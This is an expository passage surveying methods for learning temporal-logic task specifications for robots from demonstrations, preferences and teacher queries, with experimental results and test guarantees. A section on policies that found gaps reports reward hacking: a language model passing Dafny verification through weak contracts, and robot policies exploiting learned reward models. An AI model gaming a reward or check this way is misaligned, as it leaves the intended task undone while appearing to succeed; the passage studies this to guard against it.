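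Learning weights from preferences also can't add a clause that is missing from the formula. Suppose the robot should avoid wet floors, but the formula doesn't include that rule. Two traces with identical margins get the same score under any weights, even if one crosses a wet floor. If the wet floor in the comparisons is far from the router, the learner may fit the person's answers by giving more weight to closeness to the router. The robot may then stay near the router even when the floor there is wet and the floor further away is dry. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay say the main limitation of their method is that an expert must write the formula, and an expert can leave out a clause by mistake.

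The guarantee also does not help when every available trace violates the formula. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a car that must reach its goal without leaving its lane or entering a blocked area, but the blocked area lies across the lane. The weights then determine which rule the car breaks.

In Karagulle and colleagues' version, this can reverse what the person meant. Someone who wants more room around people might get k = 3, which puts the larger weight on the router clause. Coming half a metre too close to a person then scores −0.5, while going half a metre too far from the router scores −1.5, so the robot crowds the person rather than leave the router's range. Mehdipour and colleagues' original definition avoids this. With two clauses, it multiplies a satisfied clause's margin by one minus its importance and a violated clause's margin by its importance. The same preferences give the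 people clause an importance of 0.75. Coming too close to the person then scores −0.375 and going too far from the router scores −0.125, so the robot leaves the router's range instead.

### Learning the formula from preferences

Learning the formula itself requires an assumption that connects preferences to acceptability. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, assume that nobody prefers an unacceptable trace to an acceptable one. (This is Ameesh Shah, not the Shah of the table-setting experiments.) If a guest prefers "plate, bowl, fork" to "plate, bowl", this eliminates every formula that accepts "plate, bowl" but rejects "plate, bowl, fork", including the overfit formulas C and D.

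Each preference for one execution over another rules out a quarter of the 65,536 ways to divide the table-setting executions, whereas a demonstration rules out half. Underconstrained formulas are harder to eliminate. Formula A, which requires only a bowl, is ruled out only if the person prefers some table without a bowl to one with a bowl. No comparison can rule out the formulas "true" and "false", because "true" accepts every trace and "false" rejects every trace. The program therefore also asks for yes-or-no labels on single traces.

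Ameesh Shah and colleagues tested the method on the rule that a robot must dry off between stepping in water and recharging. As they raised the penalty for requesting labels, the program requested fewer of them and needed about two extra comparisons for each label it avoided. That could be worthwhile if people find comparisons easier, but the experiment used a simulated teacher, so it didn't test this. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) presents a related method that combines comparisons with queries in which the teacher checks a complete guess.

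Rahmani and Fu (2025) use only comparisons in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*. Their algorithm learns an automaton that sorts traces into ranks, some of which may be incomparable. Finding the smallest automaton that fits the comparisons is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. But they prove that theirs quickly recovers the correct automaton if the sample contains certain informative comparisons.

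In tests on a simulated bee robot that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids, the program recovered the correct automaton in one of ten runs when it had 50 event sequences, each compared with half of the others. With 200 sequences it succeeded in nine of ten runs, but this takes about 10,000 comparisons, all answered without error, and the drivers had found 50 comparisons a burden.

Even a perfect result would only rank runs, not specify which ones are acceptable. In the bee example, the lowest rank contains runs in which the robot pollinates nothing, only daisies, or only orchids. The user's comparisons would be the same whether they considered these runs failures or just the least welcome of several acceptable outcomes.

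## Can questions to the teacher pin the formula down?

Comparisons rank runs, but they don't show where the acceptable ones end. A membership query does, because the learner shows the teacher one trace and asks whether it is acceptable. In the table-setting example, two such questions separate the four formulas that fit "plate, bowl":

| Formula | Accepts "bowl" alone? | Accepts "plate, fork, bowl"? |
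|---|---|---|
| A = F bowl | Yes | Yes |
| B = F bowl AND (NOT bowl U plate), the target | No | Yes |
| C = B AND G NOT fork | No | No |
| D = F bowl AND G NOT fork | Yes | No |

The person who wants B answers no and then yes, and only B fits both answers. Repeating "plate, bowl" could not have singled out B, because all four formulas accept it. Judging a bad run is also easier than producing one. Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, note that users get confused if a system asks them to show how not to do a task.

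Two answers are enough here only because the learner has four candidates. If formula E, which requires the plate and the bowl in either order, were also a candidate, the learner would have to ask about "bowl, plate" too, because E gives the same two answers as B. If the learner considered all 65,536 ways to divide the 16 executions, each answer would settle only one execution, so the teacher would have to label all 15 they hadn't demonstrated.

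### Asking about the most doubtful execution

In their paper on interactive robot training, Shah and colleagues choose questions by uncertainty sampling, which means asking about the case whose label the learner is least sure of. The robot keeps a Bayesian belief over formulas, so the probability that an execution is acceptable is the total probability of the formulas it satisfies. The robot looks for an execution whose probability of being acceptable is as close as possible to 50% and performs it. The teacher then says whether it was acceptable.

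Suppose two demonstrations of "plate, bowl" leave the belief at 4% for A, 16% for B (the target), 64% for C (which is overfit) and 16% for D. Another "plate, bowl" is certain to be acceptable, and "fork, bowl" has only a 4% chance. The bowl alone and "plate, fork, bowl" are both at 20%, and no execution is closer to 50%. If the robot performs "plate, fork, bowl" and the teacher accepts it, C and D are eliminated (assuming a contradicted formula is ruled out entirely) and B rises to 89%. If the robot then places the bowl alone and the teacher rejects it, only B is left.

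Shah and colleagues explain the method with a belief that contains only C and D. Both formulas accept "plate, bowl" and reject every execution with a fork, so the robot would learn nothing from trying any of these. Instead, it places the bowl alone, which D accepts and C rejects. But if the target is B, the teacher rejects the bowl alone and the robot becomes more confident in C. It never tries a fork, because uncertainty sampling selects executions that the robot is unsure about, and its belief gives a fork no chance of being acceptable.

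The robot also has to perform the execution whose acceptability is in doubt. This is harmless when the worst outcome is a badly set table, but a simulation would be a better way to ask whether the robot may enter a room where people are working.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in their simulated world of waypoints and threats. For each number of questions from one to six, they ran 200 simulations, each with a new target formula. They taught every target in three ways, always starting with two correct demonstrations:

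- **Active:** the robot performed the most uncertain execution, and the teacher labelled it.
- **Random:** the robot acted at random, and the teacher labelled the result.
- **Batch:** the teacher gave further correct demonstrations, one for each question in the other two conditions.

The robot was about as confident after batch teaching as after active teaching, but its beliefs matched the targets less well, as with the repeated "plate, bowl" demonstrations earlier. The gap between the methods widened as the number of executions grew.

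The choice of question matters. The teacher also labelled executions in the random condition, but random questions left the robot less certain than active ones did, and its beliefs matched the targets less well. A random run probably breaks several rules at once, in which case it violates most candidate formulas and the teacher's "no" eliminates few of them.

Shah and colleagues drew the targets from the priors they had designed for their learner, so every target fitted the template. This gave all three methods an advantage they might lack in practice.

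### Teaching a real robot to set a table

Shah and colleagues then asked people to teach a robot arm. Fifteen participants demonstrated in person, and another 12 operated the robot remotely because of the COVID-19 pandemic. There were five objects and two tasks:

- **Task 1:** put all five objects on the table, with the dinner plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order.
- **Task 2:** put down the dinner plate and then the bowl, and leave out the small plate. The knife and fork are optional.

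Each participant gave two demonstrations, answered three questions and then watched three test runs.

| Result | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 6 |
| Test runs with a wrong table setting | 0 | 0 |
| Exact formula ranked first | 14 | 2 |
| First-ranked formula wrong by one clause | 4 | 2 |
| Median similarity of the belief to the target | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The robot made no mistakes in the test runs, although its first-ranked formula was wrong for 11 of the 27 participants. This can happen because the robot plans for the whole belief, so other formulas can supply a rule that the first-ranked one lacks. It can also happen because this kind of test doesn't reveal unnecessary rules. Task 2, which is almost the same as the running example, has 19 acceptable executions. A robot that wrongly believed knives and forks were banned would pass by putting down the plate and the bowl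 every time.

The test runs were better at revealing missing rules than superfluous ones. Suppose the robot had not learned in Task 1 that the small plate goes before the bowl, and chose at random among the orders it considered acceptable. It would fail about half its runs and pass all three only one time in eight. The study is reasonable evidence that the robots learned the rules they needed, but it provides little evidence about whether they also learned rules they didn't need. Shah and colleagues don't report which clauses were missing and which were superfluous.

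The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the three questions contributed. Participants might have done just as well by giving five varied demonstrations and answering no questions.

### Comparing the best guess with a rival

Shah and colleagues' learner builds formulas from a template and adjusts their probabilities. Roy and Huang instead consider every LTLf formula up to a certain size and depth of nesting, and each answer eliminates the formulas that disagree with it. Their program works as follows:

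1. The teacher labels some initial traces.
2. The program lists the formulas that agree with all the labels so far. This list is called the version space. The smallest formula on it becomes the hypothesis.
3. The program picks another formula from the list, called the rival, and looks for a trace that one of the two accepts and the other rejects.
4. If no such trace exists, the two formulas mean the same thing, and the program discards the rival without asking the teacher anything.
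5. If there is one, the teacher labels it. Either answer contradicts one of the two formulas. If it contradicts the hypothesis, the rival becomes the new hypothesis. The program also removes every other formula that disagrees with the answer.
6. The program returns to step 3, and stops when it can no longer distinguish any remaining formula from the hypothesis.

Here is the procedure on the four table-setting formulas, starting from the demonstration "plate, bowl" and taking rivals from smallest to largest:

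| Hypothesis | Rival | Question | Answer | Formulas left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | "fork, bowl" | No | B, C, D |
| D | B | "bowl" | No | B, C |
| B | C | "plate, bowl, fork" | Yes | B |

This takes one question more than necessary. Roy and Huang also tried choosing the rival whose distinguishing trace divides the list most evenly. Here the program would start by comparing A with B or C, because the bowl alone divides the four formulas two against two. It would need only two questions in total. In their experiments, the order of rivals changed the average number of questions by at most 3%, as long as the program eventually compared them all.

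To find a distinguishing trace, the program keeps track of what each formula still requires after each step. For example, once the bowl is on the table, A requires nothing more and B can no longer be satisfied, so placing the bowl is enough to distinguish them. The program tries short traces first, which should make its questions easier to judge. In the worst case the search grows doubly exponentially with the size of the formulas, but most comparisons in the experiments ended while the program was still trying short traces.

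### When the procedure is certain to succeed

Roy and Huang prove that the program ends with a formula equivalent to the target under these conditions:

- The target is one of the formulas the program searches.
- The program finds a distinguishing trace for any two formulas that differ in meaning.
- The program compares the hypothesis with all remaining rivals before it stops, and does not use hints to exclude formulas.
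- Every answer is correct.

Correct answers never eliminate the target. Each question eliminates at least one formula, along with everything equivalent to it, so the questions eventually end. Every formula still on the list, including the target, is then equivalent to the hypothesis. If the formulas have N different meanings, the program needs at most N − 1 questions. For A, B, C and D the limit is three, the number in the table above.

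Ameesh Shah and colleagues make the same basic point in their work on preferences, that a learner can go through any finite set of candidates in pairs and ask about a trace on which the two disagree. Roy and Huang contribute a program that does this for millions of temporal formulas with few questions.

The restriction to finitely many formulas is essential. In the earlier example, the correct rule is that the warning lamp must always be on, and each rival rule also limits a run to some number of steps. However many traces the teacher labels, some rival has a limit longer than all of them, so it agrees with every label. The learner might have the right formula, but it could never rule out all the others. *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries* (2022) studies this problem for database queries written in parts of LTL, examining when a finite set of labelled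 examples can fit only one query.

### How many questions it takes

Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas. For 20 of them, the program could ask about any trace. The other 16 belonged to four small simulated worlds (an office, a taxi and two rooms with a locked door), and the program could ask only about traces that could occur in those worlds. A second program that knew the target served as the teacher. They ran the test five times for each target, starting each run with ten randomly generated traces.

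| Result | Any trace allowed | Simulated worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 80 |
| Correct when the program compared all rivals | 100 | 80 |
| Correct when it compared only three at a time | 64 to 100, depending on their order | 40 to 64, depending on their order |
| Average labels when it compared all rivals | 16.2 | 12.5 |

In the simulated worlds, "correct" means only that the formula agrees with the target on every trace possible in that world.

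The experiment met the theorem's conditions, so the perfect scores were expected. The number of questions is more informative, because the theorem's upper limit on it is far too high to be a useful estimate. Roy and Huang report an average of 6.2 questions beyond the ten initial traces when any trace was allowed, and 2.5 in the simulated worlds.

The figure of 2.5 is probably too low. Some runs in the simulated worlds used only five labels in total, which suggests that the ten initial traces included duplicates and the program counted each distinct trace once. When the program compared three rivals at a time, from smallest to largest, it used 8.7 labels on average, including the initial ones. If both versions started from the same traces, comparing all rivals must have taken at least 3.8 further questions on average, which is still a small number.

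When the program compared its hypothesis with only three rivals at a time, every failure happened because it stopped too early. It returned the hypothesis when none of the three led to a question, even though formulas with other meanings were still on the list. On unrestricted traces, this happened most often when the program chose the rivals that behaved most like the hypothesis, because many of them were the hypothesis written differently. Comparing all rivals added at most 3.8 questions on average, which seems a small increase for avoiding these failures.

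Larger formulas need more questions. When any trace was allowed, the average number of labels needed rose from 10.6 for targets of size 2 to 20.9 for targets of size 7, and the longest run needed 32. Computing time and memory become a problem before the number of questions does. With a size limit of 8, the program generated up to 5.1 million formulas and took about eight seconds. In one run with a limit of 9, it generated 31.4 million formulas, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 GB of memory.

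By the same measure, the 12-clause rule for setting a dinner table, from the earlier work on Bayesian inference, has a size of about 38. Roy and Huang's program could not come close to listing all formulas of that size. The Bayesian learner can handle the rule because its template excludes nearly all other formulas. The delivery robot's rule doesn't fit that template, but it has a size of only 7, and Roy and Huang's program found it with 20 labels, or 16 with a hint.

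### Hints in ordinary language

A label can mark a trace as unacceptable, but it doesn't identify what is wrong with it. Roy and Huang therefore let the teacher give hints at two levels. At the first level, the teacher identifies the kind of problem, such as a missing event or events in the wrong order. At the second, the teacher states a requirement, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery", which then has to be translated into a formula. The experiments assumed that this translation was perfect.

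The program can use a hint to decide which rivals to compare first, or it can search only the formulas that fit the hint and consider others if none of those agrees with the labels. These are the results when the program compared all rivals:

| Use of the hint | Effect of a correct hint | Successful runs with a wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of problem, to order the rivals | About 1% fewer labels | 100 of 100 with any trace allowed, 80 of 80 in simulated worlds |
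| Kind of problem, to exclude formulas | 10% fewer labels with any trace allowed, 16% fewer in simulated worlds | 74 of 100 with any trace allowed, 43 of 80 in simulated worlds |
| Stated requirement, to exclude formulas | 12% fewer labels with any trace allowed, 13% fewer in simulated worlds | 58 of 100 with any trace allowed |

In the table-setting example, a wrong hint can leave the program with the wrong formula. Suppose the teacher says by mistake that forks are never allowed. The program then sets A and B aside and considers only C and D. It asks about the bowl alone, the teacher rejects it, and the program returns C. Because C agrees with every label, the program never reconsiders A or B and never asks about a fork.

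Using hints to exclude formulas seems unwise unless the hints are almost always right. A correct hint saves about two labels, not counting the effort of giving the hint. A wrong one reduced the success rate to between 54% and 74%, even though Roy and Huang chose wrong requirements that ruled out as few of the short acceptable traces as possible. Some of the failures may be harmless, though. In one, the learned formula differed from the target only on the empty trace.

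Using hints to order the rival formulas is safe, but it helps very little if the program compares them all anyway. It helps more when the program compares only three at a time. In the simulated worlds, correct hints of this kind raised the number of successful runs from 40 to 64 out of 80.

The questions themselves can also be in natural language. *ClarifySTL* (2026) starts from a written requirement that may be ambiguous and generates several STL formulas for it. A language model translates the formulas back into ordinary language, compares the translations and asks the user what they meant. This produced better questions than having the model compare the formulas directly.

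### Questions can't supply a missing formula

Some earlier active learners required more of the teacher. *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic* (Camacho and McIlraith, 2019) uses equivalence queries. The learner proposes the smallest formula that fits the examples, and the teacher either confirms it or supplies a trace that the formula misclassifies. Seven traces were enough to learn "p U q", and the number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the formula. But the teacher was a program that could compare two formulas exactly, and a person who could do that would have much less need of the learner.

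In *Active Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Linard and Tumova (2020) query the system whose behaviour they want to describe. Their learner uses the answers to build a decision tree of STL formulas. Its hypotheses converged on the right behaviour in experiments, but Roy and Huang point out that there is no proof they always will.

Gavran and colleagues rely on input that an ordinary user could provide. The user describes a task in words and demonstrates it once in a simulated world where a robot moves and picks up objects. Their program, LtlTalk, assumes that the user did no more than necessary, so it treats a version of the demonstration that stops early as a negative example. It then generates five formulas that fit the examples and resemble the description, and shows the user simulated runs that distinguish between the formulas.

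LtlTalk found the target formula in 38 of 50 runs, five on each of ten tasks, and asked an average of 2.4 questions per run. Before any questions, it had ranked the target first in only 15 runs, so the questions helped. But the target was among the five initial formulas in exactly 38 runs. The questions therefore identified the target whenever it was on the initial list, but couldn't recover it otherwise.

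Ten of the 12 failures came from two tasks whose target formulas had size 5, but LtlTalk considered only formulas up to size 4. Raising the limit solved one of the tasks. In the other, the user wanted one item from each of two places and didn't care about the order. LtlTalk returned a formula that required the order used in the demonstration, and the correct formula was not among its five candidates. This is the same kind of overfitting as in C. A second demonstration solved the problem, which suggests that questions and varied demonstrations work best together.

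Roy and Huang's program keeps every formula that fits, so it would not drop the correct formula from a shortlist in this way. But it needs a size limit, and in their experiments Roy and Huang set the limit one above the target's size, which a real user wouldn't know. If the limit is too low, the program may run out of formulas, in which case the user at least learns that something is wrong, or it may return a wrong formula that agrees with every answer. Roy and Huang list removing the assumption that a suitable limit is known as future work.

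### When the teacher makes a mistake

Roy and Huang's simulated teacher never made mistakes. In their program, one wrong answer permanently eliminates the target formula. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 56% of runs with 16 labels would contain at least one mistake and so could not end with the right formula. With a 1% chance, 15% of runs would still contain a mistake.

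Real teachers are likely to make some mistakes. Ameesh Shah and colleagues cite earlier studies for the view that people are "relatively bad at answering membership queries". Their program can detect and ignore a limited number of answers that contradict each other, but efficient questions produce few contradictions. In the table at the start of this section, every possible pair of answers fits one of the four formulas. If the teacher mistakenly accepts the bowl alone and then correctly accepts "plate, fork, bowl", the learner returns A, which allows a bowl without a plate, and nothing reveals the error.

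A Bayesian learner can recover from a wrong answer, because the answer makes the target formula less probable without eliminating it, but the learner needs further answers to outweigh the mistake. In either case, a learner that guards against errors has to ask more questions than it would with a perfect teacher, and Roy and Huang's averages don't include those extra questions.

Extra questions help less if the teacher keeps making the same mistake. Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, studied the effect of wrong answers on a learner that infers automata from a large number of membership queries. When errors were random, the learned automaton was very often closer to the original than the noisy answers were, but when errors followed a regular pattern, it was closer to the noisy answers. By analogy, a learner might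 overcome a teacher's occasional slips, but it would learn a rule that ignores the order if the teacher never notices whether the plate went down before the bowl.

Letting the teacher decline to answer may also help. *L\*LM* (2024) asks a language model, instead of a person, yes-or-no questions about a described task, and the learner did better when the model could also answer "unsure". Roy and Huang allow that answer for hints but not for labels, so a person who has never considered whether the fork may go down before the plate would have to guess at a label, and the program would treat the guess as a fact.

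## Why can a formula that passes its tests still allow unintended behaviour elsewhere?

A teacher can answer every question correctly and still get a formula that fails in another environment, because the questions may cover only what can happen in the robot's current one. When Roy and Huang tested their learner in simulated environments, they counted a formula as correct if it agreed with the target on every trace possible in that environment. They call two formulas φ and ψ equivalent relative to an environment E when no trace in L(E), the set of traces E can produce, satisfies one and violates the other.

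One of the worlds, Taxi, is a small grid in which a taxi fetches a passenger. The proposition p is true while the passenger is in the taxi, and g is true after delivery. The formulas F g ("eventually deliver") and F(p AND F g) ("pick up, then deliver") accept exactly the same traces in this world, because a passenger can't reach the destination without riding in the taxi. No demonstration or label from this world can therefore separate them. Roy and Huang's program starts with the smallest formulas, so it returns F g even when the teacher means the longer one.

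### A passenger who can walk

Suppose passengers can now also walk to the destination, and the software detects a delivery by checking whether the passenger is standing there. The two formulas come apart:

| Execution | F g | F(p AND F g) |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi picks up the passenger and drives to the destination | Accepts | Accepts |
| The taxi stays parked and the passenger walks | Accepts | Rejects |
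| The taxi stays parked and the passenger waits | Rejects | Rejects |

If the teacher wanted the passenger to get a ride, F g (the passenger eventually arrives) is underconstrained, and a taxi that saves fuel will stay parked and let the passenger walk. If the teacher only wanted the passenger to arrive, F(p AND F g), which also requires a pickup, is overfit because it would make the taxi pick up someone who had already walked there.

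A different starting point can have the same effect. In Roy and Huang's office world, the robot always starts in the same unlabelled cell, so a formula that requires it to start in a labelled cell rejects every possible trace. "office OR G NOT plant" is therefore equivalent there to "G NOT plant", which requires the robot to avoid the plants. If the robot starts in the office instead, the longer formula allows it to drive over every plant.

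Such coincidences seem to be common. When the program compared all rivals, it discarded about 300 formulas per run in the simulated worlds because they were equivalent to its hypothesis. With unrestricted traces, it discarded only 12 to 20, even though it generated far more formulas. It returned the target formula itself in 30 of 80 runs in the simulated worlds and in 85 of 100 with unrestricted traces. Some of the other 50 formulas from the simulated worlds may be harmless rewordings, but Roy and Huang don't report how many would classify traces differently from the target in another world.

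### What a passed test certifies

A user can test a learned formula on new random traces, and Roy and Huang prove a guarantee for this procedure. If a formula's error is greater than ε, the chance that it passes P independent tests is at most (1 − ε)^P, which is no more than e^(−εP). Setting e^(−εP) equal to δ gives ε = ln(1/δ)/P. So with probability at least 1 − δ, either the formula fails a test or its error is at most ln(1/δ)/P.

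For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3:

| Tests passed | Upper limit on the error |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |

The user has to settle on the formula before drawing the test traces, so a formula changed after a failed test needs a new set. The labels also have to be correct, and few people would label 1,500 traces.

Roy and Huang applied the test to 720 formulas from the version of their program that compares only three rivals at a time. On unrestricted traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the simulated worlds, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests exposed only 21: all 15 in the rooms with a locked door, 6 of 105 in the office and none of 15 in the taxi world.

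The wrong formulas that passed their tests misclassified at most 0.2% of 20,000 random runs. A formula with an error rate of 0.2% has an 89% chance of passing 60 tests and a 55% chance of passing 300. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the error rate is probably below 5% or 1%.

The tests in the simulated worlds were runs of random actions, ten steps long on average, and a taxi driven at random will rarely deliver anyone in ten steps. If the target is F g ("eventually deliver"), a formula that rejects every run gives the same result as the target on all runs without a delivery. Its measured error is therefore tiny, even though it misclassifies every successful run. Some of the undetected formulas in the office were probably of this kind, because requiring the robot to start in a labelled cell amounts to rejecting every run. A planner would expose this mistake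 immediately because it would find no plan, but it would not expose an underconstrained formula in the same way because it would find a plan.

### From a rare mistake to a certain one

The error in the theorem is an average over test traces, but a planner picks the trace that scores best on its objective among those that satisfy the formula, rather than one at random. A missing rule often makes a better-scoring trace available.

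Suppose the table-setting formula A requires only a bowl and is tested on tables that people have laid. If one table in a thousand has only a bowl and all the others satisfy the target, A wrongly accepts 0.1% of tables and has a 94% chance of passing 60 tests. But a robot that satisfies A with the fewest placements will lay only the bowl every time, so A wrongly accepts 100% of the robot's own executions.

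If the planner produces no trace more than c times as often as the test distribution does, its error is at most c times the average error on the tests. In the example, the planner produces the bowl alone a thousand times as often as the tests do, so the limit is 1,000 × 0.1%, or 100%, which doesn't rule out any error rate.

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that doing well on every possible distribution of inputs is the same as being right on every input. So if a planner may produce any trace, it isn't enough for a formula to be right on average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in language models. Optimising a learned reward changes which responses the model gives, and the new responses may have been rare or absent in the data used to fit the reward.

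When a formula omits a rule, a robot following it may break that rule in only some runs. Shah and colleagues' robot followed a formula with a missing ordering rule and broke that rule in only about half its runs, because neither order took less effort. If the wrong order had saved a movement, a robot that minimised effort would have used it in every run.

### Pushing on a threshold

When a program infers an STL formula's threshold from data, a large robustness margin may mean only that the robot is doing something no demonstrator did. An optimiser that tries to increase robustness could therefore encourage such behaviour, even though rewarding a larger margin seems reasonable.

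For example, suppose people carry soup at speeds between 0.3 and 0.8 metres per second, and the learner returns "speed is always at most 0.8". The formula's robustness is 0.8 minus the robot's highest speed, so a robot that maximises robustness stands still. A robot that minimises travel time while satisfying the formula drives at 0.8 all the way, including around corners where everyone slowed down.

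When a formula sets limits on both sides, the margin is largest midway between them. In the corridor experiment, TeLEx returned a single box that ran from −1.35 to 1.27 in the y direction, so the margin in that direction is largest at −0.04, about halfway between the two groups of paths. Rewarding a larger margin would therefore draw the robot towards the gap between the groups, where the obstacle is.

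### Policies that found the gaps

Several experiments from 2026 show policies exploiting a flawed specification or reward. None used temporal logic, so they are evidence about optimisation in general and don't measure how often policies exploit flaws in learned formulas.

The closest case is a master's thesis by Tan (2026), *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. Tan trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, whose verifier checks each program against a formal contract. The contracts came from a benchmark of programming tasks, not from demonstrations. A program that passed the verifier received a reward of 1, and one that only compiled received 0.1. On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581.

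Tan then examined the programs logged for five of those tasks and found that some earned the reward without solving the problem. In one task, the contract required only that the result be at least zero, so a program that always returned zero passed. In another, the contract included a function that computed the answer, so the program could call it. A separate check kept the model from weakening the contracts, but these contracts had gaps from the start. Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the improvement came from exploiting these gaps.

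The other experiments used neural networks that score a robot's progress from images. *Robometer* (2026) reports that an existing reward model, RoboReward, often gave the highest score when the robot handled the wrong object. A robot trained on those scores often dropped corn into a dish rack instead of a pot. The paper proposes its own reward model, also called Robometer, as an improvement.

*CriticHack* (2026) later found a similar problem with Robometer itself. In a simulated drawer task, the robot started with 17.2% successes and 14.1% failures in which it acted on the wrong object. All five training runs with Robometer raised both rates. Five runs that used the simulator's record of task completion raised success at least as much and left wrong-object failures unchanged. The task, layout and training method were the same, so the learned reward must have caused the extra failures. Three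 runs with a version of RoboReward also raised both rates.

These figures leave out some of the unwanted behaviour. *CriticHack* counts a wrong-object failure only if the task fails, so a robot that opens the correct drawer and also the wrong one counts as a success.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot learned to assemble a nut using rewards from a model that interprets images and text. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The reward model had often indicated success too early, and the robot learned to produce situations where the model made this mistake.

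### Demonstrations from more than one place

Demonstrations from a second environment can distinguish between formulas that look the same in the first. In the earlier coffee experiment, demonstrations on a second floor plan revealed an ordering rule that those on the first did not. Chou and colleagues then used the full formula to plan a path in a third environment. They supplied the locations of the mug, the coffee machine and the goal on both floor plans, so the experiment tested whether the logic carried over but did not test whether the robot could recognise a mug in a new place.

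Adding an environment never increases the number of formulas that remain equivalent, but it separates two formulas only if it allows a behaviour that satisfies one and not the other. Ten more cities in which passengers never walk would not separate F g from F(p AND F g), so someone has to think of including a city where passengers can walk.

Another option is to query the teacher about traces that can't happen yet. When Roy and Huang's program can use any trace, it can present one in which a passenger arrives without ever entering the taxi, and the teacher's answer distinguishes the two formulas. If the earlier conditions for certain success hold, the learned formula is equivalent to the target everywhere, as long as the propositions keep their meaning. However, the teacher has to judge runs that may seem absurd, so Roy and Huang let the program restrict its queries to possible traces.

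### Testing the plan instead of random runs

Directed questions find rare disagreements with far fewer tests than random testing needs. In the simulated worlds, comparing all rival formulas eliminated every wrong one with only a few extra labels, while 300 random tests missed most of them. This comparison requires a complete model of the environment. If the program can only sample possible traces, its failure to find a disagreement doesn't prove that there is none.

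A user can also give the formula to the planner and check whether the optimal plan is acceptable. For formula A, the planner returns the bowl alone, so the first test exposes the missing rule. Chou and colleagues' search for a trajectory with a lower objective value automates a version of this check.

The test result depends on which plan is easiest for the robot at the time. Formula E requires a plate and a bowl in either order. If the planner proposes "plate, bowl", the user will approve it and never learn that E also allows the wrong order, "bowl, plate". Moving the bowls closer to the robot could later make the wrong order easier. This kind of test also misses most overfit rules. Formula C bans forks, but the user won't notice the ban because C's only plan is "plate, bowl", which is acceptable.

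Testing can continue during training. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) learn a reward machine, an automaton that tracks progress through a task and gives rewards. Their program learns a new machine whenever the robot produces a trace that doesn't seem to fit the current one. Robots trained this way did about as well as those with handwritten machines, even though the labels were noisy.

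This works because the environment reports whether the robot has reached the goal, so the program can detect when the machine rewards a run that didn't reach it. A robot that learns to set a table from demonstrations has no such signal unless a person checks the table. Its runs will also become more alike as training proceeds, so they will test less of the formula.

### Staying close to tested behaviour

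The remaining approach is to accept an imperfect specification and limit how far the optimiser may move from familiar behaviour. If the tested error is 0.2% and the planner produces no trace more than five times as often as the tests did, the planner's error is at most 1%.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a method of this kind for numerical rewards. The method penalizes the trained policy for visiting states and taking actions at different rates from a reference policy. In all the environments tested, this improved performance on the true reward, which the policy did not see during training.

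Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove how much the true reward must improve under such conditions. They scale both the true reward and the learned one to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards there, m the new policy's average learned reward, and χ² a measure of how far the new policy departs from the reference. The true reward then improves by at least

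r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

With r = 0.9 and m = 1, this gives:

| Departure from the reference, χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|
| 2 | +0.46 |
| 5 | +0.03 |
| 10 | −0.41 |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, an improvement stops being guaranteed soon after χ² passes 5. If we apply the same measure to whole executions, χ² is 999 for a robot that always lays only the bowl when people do so once in a thousand times.

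The reference must also be behaviour worth staying close to. Runs of random actions, like those in Roy and Huang's tests, would be a poor choice because a taxi that stays close to them will rarely deliver a passenger. Demonstrations are better, but a robot that stays close to them loses some of the freedom that a formula was supposed to provide.

The theorem also requires the new policy to use only behaviour that the reference policy sometimes shows, because the correlation gives no information about the true reward of any other behaviour. Moving to a new environment can break this condition. In the original taxi world, no passenger ever arrived on foot, so the theorem doesn't cover a taxi that stays parked while its passenger walks.

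## How well do people write and check formulas themselves?

Instead of inferring a formula, a person can write one, but people often get that wrong too. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) is the first study of how people misunderstand LTL. The study began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL at a research talk and the rest of the audience didn't notice.

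### Writing, reading and judging a trace

In the first of four rounds, 90 students in an applied logic course wrote translation questions and answered each other's. The later rounds reused the questions that had exposed the most misunderstandings, with 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. The tasks in these rounds were translating English sentences into LTL, translating formulas into English, and deciding whether a trace satisfies a formula.

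| Task | Wrong answers, 57 students | Wrong answers, 29 researchers | Wrong answers, 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Does this trace satisfy this formula? | 12% | 3% | 14% |

The last row counts only the errors that Greenman and colleagues linked to a particular misconception, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. The trace questions also had yes-or-no answers, so about half of guesses would be right, and an error rate of 12% could mean that the students guessed about a quarter of the time. Even so, writing formulas was clearly the hardest of the three tasks.

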